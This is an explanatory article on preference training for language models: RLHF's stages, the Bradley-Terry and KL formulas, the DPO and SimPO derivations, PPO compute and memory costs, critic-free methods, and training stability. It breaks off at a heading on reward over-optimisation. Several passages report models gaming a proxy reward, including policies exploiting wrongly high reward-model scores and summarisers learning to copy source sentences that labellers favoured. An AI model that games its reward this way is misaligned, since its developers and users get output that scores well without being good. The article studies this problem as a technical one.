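# RLHF, DPO and SimPO: why preference training moved offline, and what AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard show

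## How language models are trained on human preferences

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It produces a response by drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model predicts text well but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

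In preference training, a person compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred one more probable. The first standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs several networks at once and has the model generate new responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO, 2024) use a fixed set of comparisons instead. Researchers often compare these methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers.

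### The three stages of RLHF

Most later work descends from the recipe that OpenAI described in 2022 for InstructGPT, a model for following instructions. It has three stages.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts and good answers, then continue next-token training on only those examples. According to Lambert, InstructGPT needed about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. The resulting model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating the answers one token at a time, but the data doesn't rank acceptable answers or include examples of answers to avoid.

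In the second stage, the SFT model generates two or more responses to a prompt and a labeller picks the best. Developers usually record this choice as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Labellers compare responses because people struggle to score them consistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores on an absolute scale, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Developers then fit a reward model to the pairs, usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. The training data for InstructGPT's reward model included 33,000 prompts.

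The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model is now called the policy, the term for anything that maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions. The policy writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each response as a whole, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Each episode consists of one prompt and one response, which is much simpler than the long sequence of moves in a video game. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, count four networks in this stage: the policy, the reward model, a frozen reference model and a critic, which PPO trains to predict future reward.

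### From comparisons to a score

Labellers provide choices and the third stage needs numbers. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. Then the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, written $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of the game. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

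Fitting the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, means choosing the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of chosen responses $y_w$ and rejected responses $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the chosen response 1 point below, the pair adds 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

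The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes nothing, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. DPO's derivation depends on this. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses, but Xiao and Zhu point out that the finished model scores one response at a time. It can therefore score a response that no labeller has read, and the third stage of RLHF relies on it to do so many thousands of times.

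The quality of that number depends on the labels, which are noisy. In the four-way comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues ran, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 46% of one set of summaries and 38% of a set of story continuations. Christiano and colleagues accounted for some of this noise in their model by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

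### The KL penalty

A policy that simply maximises the reward model's score runs into trouble, because the score is only a proxy. The reward model learned from text of the kind the SFT model writes. Far from that text its scores mean little, and an optimiser will find the places where they are wrongly high. Researchers call the result over-optimisation: the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. So the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

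$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which in practice is the SFT model (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The penalty subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward of each response. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 points.

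The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model, so a smaller value lets the policy move further to gain reward. The optimal policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the better one by 1.1 to 1 at $\beta = 10$, 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for summaries, though in a test task where they could estimate the optimum, PPO was still well short of it after two million samples. How far a policy moves in practice depends on the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

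According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and preserves some randomness in the output. It also helped define their style tasks, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was, say, cheerful, while the penalty kept it coherent and on topic. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

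The penalty cannot correct flawed labels. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained learned what labellers preferred, but this differed slightly from what the researchers wanted. The models copied whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time on news articles, and labellers still preferred the output to human-written summaries for 84% of those articles. The researchers had told labellers to mark down inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

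### Who does the labelling

Many data sets that researchers use as "human preferences" contain a model's judgements, partly because human data is expensive. Lambert puts the budget for a serious human data set at $100,000 to $1 million, more than most open projects can afford, and describes a wider shift from human to synthetic data.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which gave 255,864 responses. OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than human annotators, then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so for roughly a quarter of the prompts it scored its own response alongside three others. Lambert called the dataset arguably still the best for open preference tuning a year after its first successes.

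GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, so a method that does well on the dataset has, strictly, learned GPT-4's preferences. There is some evidence that these partly match human preferences. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four sets with human labels, where it picked the response that people preferred 67% of the time on average. That is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance, and some of the remaining disagreement must come from noise in the human labels.

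### Online, offline and on-policy

Online training samples new responses from the current policy throughout training. In the third stage of InstructGPT, for example, the policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy, which then generates the next batch. Offline training uses a data set that was complete before training began, as when a developer runs DPO on UltraFeedback. The policy generates no responses during training, and the algorithm only computes the probabilities the policy assigns to existing responses.

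A separate question is whether the data are on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the model in training or a close copy of it. UltraFeedback is off-policy for nearly any model a developer would train on it today, because its responses come from 17 other systems, some of them far weaker.

An offline data set can still be close to on-policy. In the DPO procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, has people label them, and then trains the policy starting from that same model. The data are exactly on-policy at the first update and become less so as the policy moves away from the reference model, though the pull back towards that model limits how far it moves. If another model wrote the responses, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen ones, which narrows the mismatch. Online training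 rarely uses perfectly fresh data either. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, made four passes over each batch of samples before drawing the next. On-policy is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, and any comparison between "online" and "offline" methods should take into account how old the offline data were and who wrote them.

Ziegler and colleagues' paper uses "offline" more narrowly, to mean that all the human labels were gathered at the start of training rather than throughout it. PPO kept sampling from the policy in both cases.

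### From Atari to SimPO

Christiano and colleagues established the basic loop in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared clips one or two seconds long, and 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and introduced much of the vocabulary still in use. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Human judges preferred the results to the reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). InstructGPT extended the method to instructions of all kinds in 2022, and OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT the same way, with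 small differences in how it collected data.

In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, showing that a classification loss on preference pairs could replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, who worked on Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, DPO had little visible effect until that autumn, when the teams behind those two models found that it needed a lower learning rate. Many variants followed, including SimPO in 2024, which also removed the reference model.

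Fixed data caused problems in the earliest of these papers. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found a milder problem in language tasks. They compared two summarisers, one trained on 60,000 fresh labels and the other on 60,000 old ones. Labellers preferred the one with fresh labels for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, but on simpler style tasks the two approaches performed equally well. Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labellers is expensive, so part of the gap may be noise.

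Both experiments used older labels but still sampled from the policy during training. DPO and SimPO remove that sampling too, so the policy produces no outputs during training for a reward model or a person to correct.

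## The computing cost of online RLHF

PPO samples slowly and keeps four models in memory, whereas DPO keeps two and SimPO one. How much time the offline methods save depends on the software that runs the PPO loop, which has improved a great deal since 2023.

### One iteration of PPO

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides PPO's repeating cycle into generation, preparation and training. During generation, the policy writes a response to every prompt in a batch, one token at a time. Sheng and colleagues used batches of 1,024 prompts.

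In the preparation step, the other three models process the finished responses. The reward model gives each response a single score. The reference model computes the probability it assigns to each token. The critic predicts the remaining reward at each token. Each model needs only one pass over the text, because all the tokens already exist.

PPO treats every token as a separate action, so it needs a reward for every token. In the scheme that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe, every token carries its own share of the KL penalty and the last token also carries the reward model's score:

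$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \quad (t < T), \qquad R_T = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_T \mid s_T)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_T \mid s_T)}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before $y_t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response. The token rewards add up to the penalised reward of the whole response, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

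The algorithm then works out each token's advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic expected. PPO uses a formula called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction, which counts as zero after the last token. Suppose the critic predicts 2.0 before a token and 2.5 after it, and the KL penalty on that token is 0.1. Then $\delta_t$ is 0.4. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate looks. At 0 the advantage is $\delta_t$ alone, so any error in the critic's next prediction goes straight into it. At 1 the advantage is the reward that the rest of the response actually earned, minus the critic's prediction, which is noisier but less dependent on the critic.

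In the training step, the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the clipped objective

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much the new policy has changed a token's probability. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses $\epsilon = 0.2$. With that value, if a token has an advantage of 2, making it 10% more probable raises its term from 2 to 2.2. Beyond a 20% increase, the term stays at 2.4, so raising the probability further gains nothing. If the advantage is −2, the gain stops once the token is 20% less probable. But if the policy has made this token 30% more probable, the minimum is the unclipped value of −2.6, and the gradient still lowers the probability.

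PPO clips the ratios because it uses each batch for several updates. Hu and colleagues collected 1,024 responses at a time and split them into mini-batches of 128, for eight updates per batch. Every ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, but by the eighth, the policy is learning from responses that a slightly older version of itself wrote. The critic learns from the same mini-batches by fitting its predictions to the rewards that followed. PPO then discards the batch and generates a new one.

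| Model | Generation | Preparation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | – | Weights change |
| Critic | – | Predicts future reward at each token | Weights change |
| Reward model | – | Scores each response | – |
| Reference model | – | Computes token probabilities | – |

### Memory

A model in training takes up far more memory than a frozen one. Sheng and colleagues note that the reward and reference models need only their parameters in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), while the policy and the critic also need gradients and optimiser states. A common arrangement stores weights and gradients as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each per parameter. The Adam optimiser adds 12 bytes, for a 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages of the gradients. That makes 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one. With 7 billion parameters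 per model, the totals in gigabytes are:

| Method | Policy | Critic | Reward model | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| DPO | 112 | – | – | 14 | 126 |
| SimPO | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for computing gradients, and the cache that generation needs for tokens already written. Even without these, PPO needs at least four GPUs with 80 GB each. DPO and SimPO both need two, so removing the reference model does not reduce the number of GPUs for a 7B model. The totals also depend on the numerical format. Sheng and colleagues kept gradients in 32 bits, which adds 2 bytes per trained parameter and brings the totals for PPO, DPO and SimPO to 280, 140 and 126 GB, with nearly the same ratios between them.

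The four models need not be the same size, and their sizes affect memory use more than the format does. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) trained a 13B policy with a 350-million-parameter reward model. Sheng and colleagues tested the opposite case, with 13B policy and reference models and 70B critic and reward models, because earlier work suggested that larger critic and reward models give better results. At 16 bytes per parameter for the trained models and 2 for the frozen ones, that combination needs about 1,500 GB, including 1,120 GB for the critic.

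Developers can reduce the memory needed on each GPU in several ways. They can split each model's training state across many GPUs, though this does not reduce the total. They can move optimiser states to ordinary memory, as Hu and colleagues did in all their speed tests. They can also merge the policy and the critic into one network or train only a small set of added weights, but Hu and colleagues warn that these two shortcuts can make the trained model worse.

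In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained an 8B Llama 3 model with both SimPO and DPO on eight H100 GPUs. SimPO took about 20% less time and about 10% less peak memory per GPU than a standard implementation of DPO. Both figures are close to the expected savings. Dropping the reference model reduces the calculated memory from 126 GB to 112 GB, or 11%. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so DPO does about four units of work per response (three for the policy and one for the reference model) and SimPO does three.

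Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference model's passes separately from training. The reference model and the data set don't change, so a developer can compute the model's log-probabilities once, store them, and unload the model before training starts. Meng and colleagues add that this is not standard practice. Computing the log-probabilities still takes one forward pass over the data, so SimPO keeps some of its speed advantage, though less if DPO goes through the data more than once. They left a comparison with PPO to future work, so the measured savings are relative to DPO only.

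### Why generation takes so long

To write a response of 256 tokens, the policy has to run 256 times. Each run reads all the weights from memory, 14 GB for a 7B model, to add one token to each response in the batch. The processors spend much of the time waiting for data. Training is more efficient because it handles all the tokens of a response in parallel. Yao and colleagues put generation at about 20% of the computation in their PPO stage, but in their timings of a 1.3B model it took up most of the time in each iteration.

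The share of PPO training time spent on generation varies a lot between systems. Hu and colleagues found that generation took 80% of the time when they profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B. But in their full benchmark, the times listed for each stage work out to 56% for the same model with OpenRLHF, the system they were presenting, and 69% with DeepSpeed-Chat. Across models from 7B to 70B, the share ranged from 47% to 61% with OpenRLHF and from 33% to 75% with DeepSpeed-Chat. The 33% was for the 70B model, where scoring and training had slowed down even more than generation. Sheng and colleagues measured a share of up to 81% in NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner, whose generation code lacked a cache for tokens already written.

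Removing generation entirely makes the loop about 2.3 times faster if generation takes 56% of the time, and five times faster if it takes 80%. All these shares date from 2023 and 2024, and several come from tests with responses of fixed length. Models trained to reason write much longer answers, and Lambert notes that one answer in a batch can take far longer than the others, which delays everything that depends on it.

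The PPO stage could be fairly cheap even in 2023. Yao and colleagues trained a 13B policy in 9 hours on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, generating one 256-token response to each of 131,900 prompts. The run cost about $290 at Azure's prices, far less than the six-figure budgets that Lambert gives for human preference data. On slower 40 GB cards, PPO took 10.8 of the 13.6 hours needed for the whole RLHF pipeline, while supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours and the small reward model a quarter of an hour. A developer who has to try many settings pays for many runs, and larger models cost more. Yao and colleagues put a 175B policy at about $5,100 per run.

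### Faster systems

Inefficient software accounted for much of the computing time that PPO first required. According to Yao and colleagues, existing systems often ran at less than 5% of what the hardware could do. Their system switches the policy between a mode optimised for generation and one optimised for training. On eight GPUs, it processed 6 to 19 times as much data per second as Colossal-AI, an open-source rival, and 1.4 to 10.5 times as much as a standard Hugging Face set-up.

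OpenRLHF uses vLLM, a library built only for running language models, to generate text, and places the four models on separate GPUs. Hu and colleagues report that this made PPO 1.8 to 2.5 times faster than a version of DeepSpeed-Chat they tuned themselves. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that vLLM generated text 12 times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers library with a 7B model.

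HybridFlow, released as verl, also searches for the best way to place the models. On small clusters, Sheng and colleagues found it best to put all four models on the same GPUs and run them in turn. On larger ones, it was often better to spread them out so that the policy and the critic could train at the same time. The system also shortens the switch between training and generation, which requires moving 140 GB of weights for a 70B policy. Across their tests, Sheng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.53 to 20.57 times over earlier systems.

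These figures can't meaningfully be multiplied together, because each team measured its own system against its rivals, with its own settings. For PPO, HybridFlow was on average 3.67 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF, which suggests that the two older systems were nearly level. Hu and colleagues had found OpenRLHF about twice as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. One likely reason for the difference is that they moved optimiser states out of GPU memory and Sheng and colleagues did not. HybridFlow's largest speed-up, 20.57 times, was over NeMo-Aligner, which lacked a cache. Even so, an early 2023 estimate of the computing time PPO needs seems to be several times too high.

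Another approach is to run generation and training at the same time. In the usual loop they alternate, so each has to wait for the other to finish. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran them in parallel on separate GPUs, so the policy always trained on responses from one step earlier. They used online DPO, which samples two responses from the current policy, ranks them with a reward model, and applies DPO's loss to the pair.

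With an 8B Llama 3.1 model on eight GPUs, running generation and training at the same time cut the training time by 38%. GPT-4o judged the final model's answers better than human-written ones 57.2% of the time, the same rate as for the model from the ordinary loop. Both runs used vLLM and the same division of GPUs, so the gain came from the overlap alone. On school maths problems with a 1B model, the time fell from 218 to 129 minutes. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this 68% faster because they measure speed there, but the time saved is about 40%, close to the 8B result.

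Asynchronous training has the drawback of using older samples. When Noukhovitch and colleagues made PPO take more updates on each batch of samples, its results got worse, though two updates per batch did almost as well as one. Old samples hurt online DPO the least, and they hurt larger policies less than small ones. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the problem. Algorithms correct for old samples by weighting each one by how likely the current policy is to produce it, relative to the policy that generated it. When the samples are very old, a few of them get enormous weights and dominate the update. Huang and colleagues scale down the learning rate when this happens, and report stable training on samples up to 128 steps old.

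Other recent work also aims to reduce this waiting time. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that trains on responses as they are generated, yet keeps every update strictly on-policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an algorithm that reuses old samples needs fewer of them to match or beat a standard on-policy method on competition maths and coding. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* likewise reports that reusing samples greatly reduces computing while maintaining accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from maths, code and reasoning tasks, so it is less certain how well the savings carry over to training on human preferences.

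### Online training without a critic

PPO's critic uses more memory than any other part except the policy, and its errors can destabilise training. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and PPO uses this estimate as a baseline to compare with the actual reward. A developer can get a baseline more simply by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them with each other.

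REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does this. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's token-by-token treatment is unnecessary for language models, because the reward model only scores complete responses. RLOO therefore treats the whole response as one action. It samples $k$ responses and compares the penalised reward $R_i$ of each with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

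The update raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose four responses have rewards of 3, 1, 2 and 2. The first response's advantage is its reward of 3 minus the other three's average of 1.67, which is 1.33. The second response's advantage is −1.33, and the last two have an advantage of 0.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also compares the responses in a group. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation:

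$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

For the same four rewards, this gives 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. The division makes the size of the update independent of the reward scale, so rewards of 2.1, 1.9, 2 and 2 would produce the same advantages, even though those responses are almost equally good. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio.

Without the critic, the memory needed for 7B models falls from 252 GB to 140 GB: 112 for the policy and 14 each for the reward and reference models. That is only 14 GB more than DPO needs, so most of the memory saved by going offline comes from removing the critic. Sheng and colleagues point out that on maths and coding tasks, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. The total is then 126 GB, the same as DPO's.

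Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on a dialogue data set from Anthropic, using Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference answers from the data sets. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
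| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO won every comparison, but its lead over PPO is probably exaggerated. On the dialogue data with Llama, the PPO model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four samples and 104 for DPO. It looks as if that PPO run went wrong, so RLOO's 32-point lead is weak evidence of how it compares with a well-tuned PPO. RLOO led DPO by about two points on the same data. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones. Still, the results make it hard to claim that good online training needs a critic.

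RLOO and GRPO don't reduce the computation needed for generation. They need several responses to each prompt, and Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that the better baseline requires extra sampling time. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO also can't compute any advantage until every response in the group is complete, so the slowest response holds up the rest.

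### The cost of making the pairs

DPO and SimPO train on pairs that someone must first generate and label. Meng and colleagues' measurement of run time doesn't include this work, which Cui and colleagues had already done for the dataset used in the test, UltraFeedback.

In their other experiments, Meng and colleagues made the preference pairs themselves to keep the data close to on-policy. They sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with PairRM, an existing reward model. They used the best response as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one, and discarded the other three. With roughly 64,000 prompts, this comes to about 320,000 responses, more than twice as many as Yao and colleagues generated in their whole PPO run. This method still uses a reward model, but only before training starts. Meng and colleagues got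 significantly better results when they switched to a stronger reward model.

Generating responses in advance takes less computing per response, because the job needs only the policy's weights and a fast library such as vLLM. It keeps no optimiser states in memory, and the slowest answer doesn't delay a training step. Reusing the responses saves even more. Meng and colleagues found that careful tuning was crucial for every offline method they tried, and every trial can use the same pairs. Ten trials of PPO at the scale of Yao and colleagues' run would generate 1.3 million responses, while ten trials of SimPO need only the original 320,000.

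Classical RLHF also needs preference pairs, to train the reward model, so the human labels are a smaller difference than they might seem. An offline method's pairs lose some of their value when the developer moves to a new model, because they are on-policy only for the model that generated them. For this reason, Meng and colleagues generated separate sets for Llama 3 and Mistral, and used compute to sample responses for each.

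## Why online RLHF is hard to keep stable

Better software has made PPO more efficient, but a failed run still has to start again. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as complex and often unstable, which was part of their case for DPO. "Unstable" covers several failures with different causes. Noisy gradients can push the policy in the wrong direction. The reward can also rise steadily while the answers get worse, or the policy can settle on one style of answer for every prompt. Small bugs can spoil a run even when the algorithm is sound.

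### Noisy gradients and the critic

An online method estimates from samples which way to change the policy. In the simplest version, each sampled response contributes

$$\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $b(x)$ is a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient, because raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others, and over the policy's own samples the two effects cancel. It can change the noise a great deal.

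Suppose the policy picks one of two responses with equal probability, their rewards are 11 and 10, and a single parameter makes the first one more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, each sample contributes either 5.5 or −5 to the gradient estimate. The average of 0.25 is in the right direction, but half the samples push the policy strongly towards the worse response. It takes about 440 samples for the noise in the average to become as small as the signal. With a baseline of 10.5, every sample contributes exactly 0.25. Large offsets like this can occur in RLHF because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

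Rafailov and colleagues trace PPO's instability to this problem. They rewrite the RLHF objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\log\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

The middle term, which the usual objective lacks, normalises the reward. It depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It is a kind of average reward under the reference model, weighted towards the best responses. If the reference model in the example above also gives each response a 50% chance, the term is 10.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 10.93 at $\beta = 0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues argue that without this term, the gradient can have high variance and learning can become unstable.

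Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because it runs over every possible response. A critic can estimate it, but Rafailov and colleagues say critics can also be hard to train. They add that earlier work subtracted a baseline, the reward of a single human-written answer, which is a very rough estimate of the sum. DPO's reward doesn't need a baseline.

This is a sound explanation of why a policy trained without a good baseline would learn erratically. It explains PPO's instability less well, because PPO has a critic, and Rafailov and colleagues did not measure how noisy PPO's gradients were. Methods such as RLOO also get a usable baseline from a few extra samples, without training a critic. How well the argument applies to PPO therefore depends on how bad critics are in practice.

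The critic's estimates can start out quite bad. Developers often initialise the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only finished responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows a 1B reward model's output at each token of a summary that ends "leave me alone?". The score is −1.83 after "alone", 0.24 after the question mark and 0.65 at the end. In a critic that starts with these values, the question mark raises the estimated reward by about two points. Training corrects such errors, but the policy is changing in the meantime.

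*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) compared ways of initializing the critic for a 7B policy. Starting from the reward model or the SFT model gave similar results. Training the critic alone first, until its predictions were accurate, made early training steadier. This suggests that a poor critic mostly causes fluctuations at the start, at least when the rest of the setup works.

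### What reducing the noise achieves

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started from a basic PPO with batches of 64 and added three changes one after another. They first normalised the advantages, subtracting the batch mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation. This partly corrects for a critic that is wrong by a constant, and it keeps the size of the updates steady. Then they increased the batch size, which averages the noise over more samples. Finally, they replaced the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's weights, which follows the policy slowly.

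The experiments used a 7B Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data and a 34B Code Llama model on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. A separate reward model scored the dialogue results. For code, the tests that come with each problem supplied the reward. The APPS columns give the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContest columns give the percentage solved within 10 and 1,000 attempts.

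| Set-up | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest, 10 | CodeContest, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

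On APPS, basic PPO made the model much worse than it was before reinforcement learning. With all three changes, PPO improved the model at every level of difficulty. A researcher who tried only the basic version could easily have blamed the algorithm.

Xu and colleagues say the large batch brought the most significant benefit, but in their table advantage normalisation adds more at every level of APPS. On introductory problems, it adds 20 points and the larger batch adds 4. The claim and the table may both be right if normalisation mostly brought the model back to its starting performance and the larger batch then took it clearly past that point. They added the changes in a fixed order and give one result per setting, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed.

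On dialogue, the task closest to ordinary preference training, basic PPO achieved 94% of the total gain in reward. The three changes together added only 0.012. They probably mattered more on code because the code reward was all or nothing (on APPS, 10 points for passing every test and 0 otherwise), which makes updates much noisier than a reward model's graded scores do. The dramatic figures for code are therefore weak evidence of how fragile PPO is on human preferences.

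### Over-optimising the reward model

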